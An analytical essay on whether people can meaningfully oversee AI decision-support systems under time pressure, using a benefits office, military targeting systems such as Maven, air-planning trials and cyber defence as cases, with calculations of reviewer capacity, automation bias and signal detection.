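# Human oversight of AI when decisions have to be made fast

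## What does it mean to oversee an AI system when time is short?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means a person supervises a system and can change what it does or undo its effects. Armies, security agencies and public offices rely on this oversight where software helps make decisions about people's lives, liberty or income, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk uses. But software can produce recommendations much faster than people can check them.

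Suppose a caseworker works at a housing benefit office. Overnight, software compares claimants' declared income with tax records and bank data, scores each claim for the likelihood of fraud, and sorts the claims by score. In the morning, a name near the top of the list appears on her screen with a red flag and a recommendation to suspend payment. She can open the file, telephone the claimant, ask a colleague, or simply press "approve". If she approves, the claimant gets no money in the next payment run and may miss the rent. The decision has gone from data to recommendation to approval to action, and she took part only in the approval. An analyst in a military headquarters who approves a recommended target has the same role, but the action that follows is a strike.

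Such software is an AI decision support system. It analyses data and recommends or ranks options, but leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) makes this distinction for armed forces and argues that human control can fail with either kind of system. The right to reject a recommendation gives a person little control if they have no time to examine it.

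The decision window is the time between the flag appearing and the caseworker having to act on it, which in her case ends with the payment run. One flag a day leaves her plenty of time, while two hundred leave a couple of minutes each. That may exceed the office's review capacity, meaning the number of recommendations that the available staff can check properly in a given time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) put workshop participants in a milder version of this position, where nobody's life or income was at stake. They had 20 minutes to check the points that an AI model had given to 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many of them tried to check every one and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. The exercise was meant to collect ideas for better screens, so it gives no error rate.

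Cognitive overload occurs when a task demands more attention and working memory than a person has. The caseworker is overloaded when she has to keep the benefit rules, the claimant's history and two interrupted cases in her head while the list keeps growing.

Automation bias is relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. A caseworker shows it if she suspends a flagged payment although the file contains a payslip that explains the discrepancy, or if she passes a fraudulent claim because the software didn't flag it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, regards it as the chief danger in military uses of AI, ahead of faults in the technology. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting automated advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. A caseworker who remembers two embarrassing false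 alarms may dismiss the next twenty flags, most of them correct. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe both errors and argue that people override accurate output because they trust the system too little or are too confident in themselves. We can't tell from a caseworker's approval rate alone which error she is making, if either. If she approves 98 flags in 100, she may be deferring blindly, or the software may have been right 98 times.

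### In the loop, on the loop, and limits set in advance

The benefits office has a human in the loop because nothing happens until a person approves it. If the software suspended payments by itself while the caseworker watched and could reinstate them, she would be a human on the loop. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 expert seminar, makes the same distinction between approving output and monitoring with the power to intervene.

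When time is short, the practical difference between having a human in the loop and a human on the loop is what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, a caseworker must approve each suspension of benefits, so an overworked caseworker falls behind and claimants keep receiving money, some of them wrongly. With a human on the loop, the system suspends benefits unless the caseworker steps in, so some claimants lose their money without anyone having looked at their case. Which is worse depends on the action. With a missile warning, either kind of failure can be fatal, because the response may come too late for a real missile or too soon to catch a false alarm.

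People can also set limits in advance. The head of the office might bar the software from ever suspending payments to families with children, or from suspending more than fifty payments a week. Kahn describes how automatic target recognition in weapons lets operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area within which the weapon may strike. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for limits on the duration, scope and scale of the use of autonomous weapons, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene. Setting limits in advance lets people make judgements when they have time, but they have to decide about cases they have not seen.

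More human involvement at the critical moment is not always safer. Kahn gives the example of an F/A-18 fighter launched by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The US Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots stay "out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. Kahn concludes that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security. The example supports her, but it applies less well to the caseworker or the targeting analyst. The best take-off angle is a matter of physics that engineers can test thousands of times, while the caseworker has to judge whether a particular claimant lied, and the analyst whether a particular man is a combatant, from data that may be wrong.

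### Inherent and induced time pressure

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent time pressure, which comes from the event itself, from induced time pressure, which an institution creates through its choice of pace or volume.

Their example of inherent pressure is nuclear early warning, the network of sensors meant to detect an incoming attack. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and within that time a government has to establish whether the attack is real and decide what to do. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI will leave leaders more of those minutes by processing sensor data faster, as its advocates hope. A system with high average accuracy in tests may still raise a false alarm on a particular night. It may make mistakes that no human observer would make, like those researchers provoke in image recognition by slightly altering the inputs. It may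 also give no reasons that an officer can follow. Somebody therefore has to verify the alarm, which takes time. As a hypothetical example, if the software reports a launch two minutes sooner but the staff need three minutes longer to verify it, the leader has one minute less to decide. Amoroso and colleagues measured no such times, and a quick check against an independent sensor could instead leave the leader with more time. But their argument does establish that a leader's time to decide depends on more than the speed of detection.

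Their example of induced pressure is the Israeli military's alleged use of AI to produce lists of bombing targets in Gaza. The account comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the magazines +972 and Local Call. The magazines reported in 2023 that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and a source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. In a 2024 investigation of another system, Lavender, which marked individuals, a source said each approval took about 20 seconds, enough to confirm that the target was male. If the sources are right, the reviewers worked at that pace because their commanders expected it, not because a missile was incoming.

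The distinction between induced and inherent time pressure matters because slowing down removes only the induced kind. An army can give each reviewer longer by shortening its target list, hiring more reviewers or no longer rewarding volume. A government can't take an extra hour over a missile warning, because the missile would land first. Where the pressure is inherent, people can only prepare, by training, rehearsing procedures, setting limits beforehand, or deciding not to depend on a judgement that nobody could make in the time available.

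Actual cases often mix external and induced time pressure. A long target list is an induced workload, but it may include a vehicle that will drive away in five minutes, which is an external deadline. Competition also makes the two harder to tell apart. Amoroso and colleagues report that military powers fear falling behind in decision speed. To a commander whose opponent decides in seconds, the pace feels as external as a missile's flight time. The two sides together have chosen that pace, though neither can easily reverse it alone. By contrast, almost all the time pressure at the benefits office is induced, because regulations set the payment dates, a budget sets the staffing, and someone chose the score above which the software raises a flag.

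### Where these ideas come from

Engineers and psychologists studied how to divide work between people and machines long before anyone applied the question to AI. The starting point was a list of eleven statements that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951 in a report he edited on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* by Henneman, Frick and colleagues (1951). The list set out what "men are best at" and what "machines are best at" (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). It suggests giving each task to whichever side does it better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, found that researchers were still citing the list sixty years later.

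*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why that procedure works poorly, drawing mainly on process plants where computers had taken over routine control. Bainbridge observed that designers who automate everything they can leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, along with the duty to watch the computer and take over when it fails. The operator's skills decay without practice, yet a failure demands more skill than usual. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the plant. Those who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone who has to intervene at once acts on minimal information.

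Bainbridge's sharpest point is that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the designers used a computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, so it is unclear why that judgement should decide what is acceptable. She had in mind computers that follow fully specified rules. A reviewer has even less to check against when the software has learned from past cases how to score fraud.

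*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree, and the model draws on an earlier ten-step scale that runs from no help by the computer to a computer that acts alone. In the benefits office, software does nearly all of the acquiring and analysing, proposes the decision, and stops the payment once the caseworker approves. "Human in the loop" describes only her part in selecting the decision. By then the automated stages have already determined which facts she sees and in what order. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them. The caseworker, for example, used to investigate claims and now rules on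 the results of investigations she did not carry out.

### When oversight is effective

From here on, effective oversight means oversight by a person who has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues give the most exact account of the reasoning behind such a definition. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from there argue that a person is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

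- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a pseudo-option, and so is an objection in an office that ignores objections by default.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that any normal mind would wander.
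- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and has no stronger reason to let it pass.

Time pressure most directly affects the first two conditions. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and if the override is available only for an instant, the person may be unable to use it. Speed does not rule out self-control, however. Sterz and colleagues count someone who hits the stop button of a factory robot milliseconds before it injures a worker as making a real decision. This is possible because the danger is visible and the right action is obvious, but neither is true of a fraud flag. Induced pressure can also damage the fourth condition. If superiors count approvals, as the source in the Gaza reporting said they did, careful reviewers act against their own interest.

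Sterz and colleagues do not include competence among the four conditions, because they treat it as something that helps a person meet them. Overseers still need it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, repeats her point that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking for. Effectiveness also comes in degrees. In practice, "effective" means effective enough for the context, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough.

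The first three conditions are also, on their account, the conditions of moral responsibility. A caseworker who could not have known that the flag was wrong, or whose objection would have changed nothing, is therefore not morally responsible for the missed rent, even though her name is on the approval. They warn that this is not a claim about legal liability, which has its own rules. Some experimental evidence suggests that people in the role feel the same way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about how responsible people feel and does not show how well they oversee.

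### Guardrails and restrictions

Institutions that want to protect these conditions, or that doubt they can, have two broad kinds of rule available. The first, a guardrail, is a rule, limit or technical feature that permits a use of AI but restricts how people carry it out. For example, Amoroso and colleagues propose that designers slow a system down at the points where someone has to make a high-stakes judgement. The system stays in service, and the reviewer has more time to decide.

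A restriction forbids a use of AI, or a class of systems, outright. According to Amoroso and colleagues, the major nuclear powers seem to agree that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain with humans. A binding rule to that effect would forbid any system that makes the decision itself, however accurate, but would still allow early-warning software that only advises. How we classify a rule therefore depends on which use of AI we are considering. This rule would be a restriction on launch decisions by software, but for nuclear command as a whole it would be a boundary within which other uses of AI continue.

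Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She also wrote that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, in her view they should not build the process.

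## How much faster have decisions become, and what is left for people to do?

Bainbridge wanted computers to make decisions at a rate that the people monitoring them could follow. Published figures from armed forces and cyber defence give some idea of how far software now exceeds that rate. Most come from organisations that build, buy or use the software, and the figures usually record how fast it produced a target or a plan, not how long a person took to judge that output.

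### Targets and battle plans

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI decision support system for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite and drone images, and each appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. The user selects one, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the attack from the same program. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

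*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is the source of the best-known figure for Maven. It reports that in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had a staff of more than 2,000. The figure compares headcount at equal performance, and it compares exercises with a war. Probasco's team interviewed unnamed soldiers of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors. She deliberately left out operational details because the system is in use, so outsiders can't check what "matched" means.

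Throughput figures are even harder to verify. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. An unnamed official in her book also describes a fivefold gain, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the technology, speaks of cutting the process from hours to seconds. None of these figures measures accuracy. In US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Tech Brew.

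In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments, called DASH, with AI planning software. In the second, described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three plans for an attack in about 16 minutes, and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. But not all of the ten would have worked. A general involved said the errors were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, and that the developers had had only two weeks to build the tools. If an officer needed two minutes to check each plan for such errors, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three.

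The next trial, DASH-3, produced the numbers people now quote most. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that AI tools generated plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

The conditions favoured the software. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who was in charge, said that the company behind the 97% had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefings so that its software could process them. Six companies took part, and the 97% was the best tool's result. The officers had about 20 pages of new material to absorb and one hour for problems outside their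 normal training, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The organisers entered the weather by hand, as airfield closures and delays, so we can't infer from the 97% that the tools had stopped choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Generating plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit can carry out, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

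These conditions weaken the comparison of quality much more than the comparison of speed. If familiar work had let the officers plan twice as fast, the software would still have been more than nine times faster. One of the officers, Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. People still have to finish them. An article on headquarters staff in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes a move from building the analysis to questioning it, and argues that this is a fundamentally different mental task. An officer who receives a polished plan has to find the guesses in it, which she would already know if she had written it herself.

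### The attacker's pace in cyber defence

When a software maker or researcher discloses a security flaw, attackers can read the notice too. Customers then have until someone exploits the flaw to test and install a fix, called a patch. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, argues that human review can be a "structural disadvantage" in this race. Software can find a flaw and propose a patch, but the defender loses if the patch has to wait for a person to review it while the attacker's software acts without review.

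The piece relies on the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the mean time from a flaw's disclosure to its first observed exploitation. The mean fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the Clock projects one minute by 2028. These figures are a shaky basis for a forecast. Tom's Hardware notes that the Clock leaves out flaws with no known exploitation. StackHawk (2026), a security vendor that finds the trend convincing, points out that the average excludes extreme values, but that 2026 is a partial year. A flaw disclosed this June that attackers first use next spring can't yet lengthen the average, so quick attacks weigh too heavily in it. In *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026), a specialist in vulnerability data who likes the project, finds at least one significant mistake in it.

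Data from companies that investigate or catalogue attacks also show a shrinking window, but its size depends on what each company counts. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier values in Google's series. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) gives figures from the security company Rapid7. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that the company added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports the median delay.

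| Source | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security, Kutscher | Mean time from patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025, estimate) |
| CSO Online | Mean time to exploitation | 61.0 days (2024) | 28.5 days (2025) |
| CSO Online | Median time from publication to the US government's list of exploited flaws | 8.5 days (2024) | 5.0 days (2025) |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Median time from publication to VulnCheck's list | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
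| VulnCheck | Share exploited on or before the day of publication | 28.93% (2025) | 23.43% (first half of 2026) |

These numbers are weaker evidence against human review than they seem. A mean of minus seven days indicates that attackers struck, on average, a week before a patch existed, and faster approval can't help when there is no patch to approve. If the window is five days or 80 days, an hour of human review makes little difference, though a backlog of several weeks does. The review itself would determine whether a patch arrived in time only if attackers routinely needed minutes, as the Clock projects they will.

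One of Mandiant's figures does support the argument. Some criminal groups break into a network and pass the access to another group, which steals or encrypts the data. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. No analyst can review an alert in 22 seconds, so a defender who wants to act before the hand-off needs an automatic response, at least for steps that are easy to undo. But Kutscher attributes the change to groups installing each other's tools in advance, and does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The median time intruders spent in a network before anyone noticed them rose from 11 to 14 days, and in those cases defenders took far longer to detect the intruders than to decide how to respond.

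### Why the pressure falls on the reviewer

Suppose it takes 60 minutes to gather data and prepare a recommendation, and a person then spends 10 minutes reviewing it. The review takes up 14% of the 70-minute cycle. If software cuts the preparation to one minute, the review takes up 91% of an 11-minute cycle, although the person works as fast as before. Anyone who wants a shorter cycle will then look at the review, because halving it would save five minutes, while eliminating the preparation time would save only one.

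Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 60/70 and *s* is 60, so making the automated steps sixty times faster makes the whole cycle only 6.4 times faster. As long as the review takes ten minutes, the cycle can never become more than seven times faster.

Hiring more reviewers lets an organisation make more decisions an hour, but it does not shorten the wait for any single decision. Armies are using AI to raise output with fewer staff, and both changes strain review capacity. Probasco reports that army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* calculates that this is one every 3.6 seconds. If a cell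 of 20 people shared the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If each review took ten minutes, the same 20 people could handle 120 an hour, and 1,000 would take about 167 reviewers.

This time pressure is mostly induced, and the wish for speed predates the software. According to Vision of Humanity, the head of the US Air Combat Command wanted in 2000 to destroy newly detected targets within "single-digit minutes". AI adds a reason to see the human reviewer as the remaining delay. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) favour wider military use of these systems, but in *Beyond Targeting* they warn that AI does not speed up every step equally, and that leaders impressed by the fast steps may underestimate how many people and how much time a judgement call needs.

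### One option to approve

A reviewer with plenty of time can still have little to decide. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes how this happens. Software searches the images, ranks what it finds and shows the commander a single best target. The other candidates drop out before anyone sees them, so the commander can only approve or reject the one on the screen. Talbert distinguishes this triage trap from automation bias, where the commander can see the alternatives to the software's recommendation. Training the commander to be more sceptical won't reveal the candidates the software has removed.

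Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system was monitoring a hotel's surveillance feeds for a particular man. The man left by a side exit with his head lowered and in a simple disguise, and the system ranked that feed below others with more confident matches. An analyst found him only because another sensor suggested he had left. The analyst then rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration and has no data on how often it happens.

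Some filtering is unavoidable, however. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Human staffs have always decided what reaches a commander, and they leave things out too. Software can also widen the choice. In the second DASH trial, the tools offered ten plans where the staff offered three. The number of options a commander sees depends on what the institution asked for. Talbert takes the same view, calling the trap an institutional problem and blaming organisations that reward tempo over deliberation. His argument does show that counting approvals and rejections is a poor way to assess oversight, because the count leaves out whatever the software discarded.

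### More of what the law permits

The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky raise a problem that would remain even if every reviewer did the job well. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that the law of war forbids some attacks, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, and permits others, but does not oblige an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike everything the law allowed. AI loosens that last limit, so destruction could rise enormously even if every strike were lawful. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

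Shereshevsky himself says the argument is theory, not an empirical finding. Tech Brew attributes the Israeli figures mentioned earlier, from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, to a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, so they have an on-the-record source as well as anonymous ones. But they count only the targets produced, and we can't work out from them how many buildings would still be standing without the software. Shereshevsky leaves that question open. A state bent on widespread destruction might have pursued it anyway, as far as its human analysts allowed.

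Other factors can also limit strikes once targets are plentiful. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units using Maven will quickly run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up as well. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, but after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor. That is far below the 5,000 a day that Manson says the system can process. The gap may reflect restraint, but it could equally reflect a shortage of bombs or worthwhile targets. Only restraint would be evidence against Shany and Shereshevsky's argument. Supply shortages are a weak substitute for restraint, since armies are trying to fix them with AI too.

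### What the saved time is for

The most urgent argument for speed is that an opponent may not wait. The Cipher Brief piece warns of disadvantage but limits its case to settings where the difference in speed between attack and defence decides the outcome. It says people should keep making most decisions, including those in planning and intelligence analysis. It starts with cyber defence because a mistake there usually compromises a network and does not kill anyone. It also claims only that adversaries may be willing to remove the human step. The case is strong where they have done so and the action is a defence against an attack already on its way. Talbert, who wants to protect command judgement, accepts that missile defence and the interception of drone swarms may have to run at machine speed. The case is much weaker for a planned strike on a building, because the target is not going to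 move.

Checking a plan can take much less work than producing one. The piece overlooks this when it argues that there is little point in having a human reviewer unless she redoes the software's work, and little point in using the software if she does. An officer can ask whether a sensor works in fog without rebuilding the plan. But she has to know which question to ask, and the errors in the DASH trials took expertise to spot.

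Less drudgery is a more modest but better documented benefit. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe planners who retype figures from one spreadsheet into another and lose track of versions, which is tedious and causes errors. A smaller headquarters is also easier to move and hide. A Canadian officer in the third DASH trial hoped that AI would free up time "to focus on the human aspects of warfare". Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, accept that speed and scale may bring military or humanitarian advantages, but they caution that calling the software "support" presumes that it strengthens the person's role.

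The institution decides whether people get to spend the saved time on hard cases. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make this point in a proposal for planning ammunition deliveries: staff can use the time to respond faster, or to review plans for longer and explore alternatives. Cukor's estimate shows how easily faster work can use up all the saved time. If software did all the gathering and the number of cases stayed the same, analysts would have about 33 times as long to think about each one. But if 20 people do the work of 2,000, each handles 100 times as many cases. The time per case then falls to 1% of what it was, a third of the 3% they used to spend on analysis. Analysts can therefore be freed from drudgery and still have less time to think about each case. This is only an illustration, because the 3% and the staffing figure come from different settings and Cukor's estimate is rough.

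The limited evidence on actual practice suggests an emphasis on speed. According to Probasco, the general who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. Manson describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the system had flagged each target. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but supports this by describing the interface, without measuring the decisions. The published results from Maven and the DASH trials give no before-and-after figures for how long people deliberated.

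Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco sketch a process that would leave time for human review. The US military plans its air missions on a 72-hour cycle, and assigning aircraft to targets takes 12 to 18 hours of it. They expect software could draft the assignments in minutes, and people would then spend a few hours reviewing and revising them. Nobody has built this system yet, and they also propose shortening the 72-hour cycle itself.

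## What do speed and volume do to a reviewer's judgement?

Suppose a public agency receives 3,000 recommendations a day from its software, and a person needs ten minutes to check one properly. Checking them all takes 500 hours, so the agency needs 84 reviewers if each has six productive hours a day. It employs ten, which leaves them 72 seconds per case. Suppose also that 2% of the recommendations, or 60 a day, are wrong, and that reviewers catch 90% of the errors when they have ten minutes but 40% when they have 72 seconds. The ten reviewers would then miss 36 errors a day, compared with 6 for a staff of 84.

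The agency is imaginary, and the result depends most on how far the catch rate drops when people hurry, which is the hardest figure to find out. But the calculation is useful for comparing ways to use scarce time. The ten reviewers have 60 hours between them, so they could give 360 cases a full ten minutes each and let the rest through unchecked. If they picked the 360 at random, they would see about 7 errors and catch 6 or 7 of them. By rushing through everything, they catch 24. Checking fewer cases properly works better only if someone can guess where the errors are well enough for the 360 cases to include at least 27 of the day's 60 errors.

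### Memory, vigilance and the first number on the screen

Working memory is the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, put its limit at about four items when people have no chance to rehearse them. A single fraud flag can take up all four: the declared income, the bank record, the rule that connects the two and the reason the software gave. Conklin and colleagues also hold that people's processing collapses, rather than just slowing down, when they exceed the limit. If so, a reviewer's accuracy may hold up as the pace increases and then drop suddenly, and an agency can't extrapolate a safe pace from a comfortable one.

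Vigilance fails over minutes and hours. In 1983, Bainbridge cited studies showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People may start to miss problems that they are still able to recognise. In a laboratory study, professional baggage screeners worked four one-hour blocks. After the first hour they found fewer threats, but they also raised fewer false alarms and answered faster. They had become readier to let bags through, possibly to save effort. If they had only become worse at telling threats from harmless objects, we would not expect false alarms to fall.

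Adding reviewers doesn't remove this problem. With 72 seconds per case, each of the agency's ten reviewers handles 300 cases a day and meets a wrong one about once an hour. With 84 reviewers, each handles about 36 cases a day and meets a wrong one roughly every day and a half. They have more time for each case but go much longer without finding a wrong one, so we can't assume they will catch 90% of the wrong cases.

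Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers often measure how far advice moves a person with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A doctor who first estimates 20%, sees a computer's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the computer's advice a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0 and adopting it gives 1. A weight of 0.5 is sensible if the advice is as accurate as the doctor's own estimate and their errors are independent, because averaging then cancels some of the error. It is a mistake if the advice is poor and the doctor can't tell.

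Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found in *Stuck on Suggestions* that poor AI estimates influenced experts, though less than good ones did. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44, not far below the 0.55 for their own earlier estimate.

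Advice that comes first can also shorten the search for evidence. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had people look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, which they uncovered piece by piece with the mouse. When an automated aid gave its advice first, participants stopped searching weapon-free bags earlier and uncovered less of the image. This saves time if the aid is right. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found that people doing an air traffic control task with an aid were more accurate than those without one when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong.

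### Why the errors of a better system are harder to catch

A reviewer can miss an error because she can't tell it from a correct recommendation, or because she needs a lot of evidence before she objects to anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the share of wrong recommendations she objects to, and *F* the share of correct ones she objects to. Then

sensitivity: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

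criterion: *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity is her ability to tell wrong output from right output. The criterion is her reluctance to object. If she objects to 84% of the wrong recommendations and 16% of the correct ones, *d′* is 2 and *c* is 0. If she grows more reluctant, both shares fall, although she is as able as before.

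The rarer errors are, the more reluctant the reviewer should be to object. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, she will make the fewest mistakes by objecting only when the evidence is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a correct one. That ratio is 9 when 10% of recommendations are wrong and 49 when 2% are. The table applies this rule to the agency's 3,000 daily recommendations and a reviewer whose *d′* stays at 2.

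| Wrong recommendations | What the reviewer tries to minimise | Errors caught | Errors that pass | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (10%) | All mistakes equally | 138 (46%) | 162 | 48 |
| 60 (2%) | All mistakes equally | 10 (17%) | 50 | 5 |
| 60 (2%) | Missed errors, which she counts as 49 times worse | 50 (84%) | 10 | 466 |

When the software's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the share of errors a reviewer catches falls from 46% to 17%, without any loss of skill or effort. Fewer errors pass in total, so the agency is still better off. But it is relying almost entirely on the software, since review only reduces the number of errors that pass from 60 to 50. The reviewer can raise the catch rate to 84% by treating a missed error as far worse than a needless objection, but this produces 516 objections a day, nine in ten of them to correct recommendations. If someone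 spends ten minutes on each objection, that takes 86 hours, and the ten reviewers have 60 hours between them.

People don't calculate these ratios, but their behaviour moves in this direction. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites earlier research in which changing how many bags contained a target shifted screeners' response bias but not their ability to detect targets. That research concerns weapons in bags. It is reasonable to expect the same effect with errors in software output, but the table is still a theoretical illustration.

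Sensitivity may fall as well. Developers tend to find and fix glaring errors before subtle ones, so the errors that remain look more like correct output. In the earlier benefits office example, a new version of the software might stop flagging claimants who had died, an error the caseworker would have spotted at a glance, but still misread irregular wages.

In the opening calculation, better software can lead to more uncaught errors, but only where the review was good to begin with. The 84 reviewers let through 6 of 60 errors. If the software's errors halve to 30, more than 6 will get through once the reviewers catch fewer than 80% of them. The ten hurried reviewers let through 36 of 60. Even if they stopped checking altogether, only 30 errors would get through after the improvement.

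The criterion for objecting also depends on what an objection can achieve. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. They deliberately rejected all of them in fewer than 2% of decisions. The researchers think this was probably because rejection could not get the drone out of trouble.

### Does time pressure always increase automation bias?

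Many people assume that reviewers in a hurry rely more on the machine because they have less attention to spare. Experimental support for this goes back to *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) and related work by the same group. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked participants to find targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid, and varied both the time available and the aid's reliability. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more. Their results improved when it was highly reliable and got worse when it was not.

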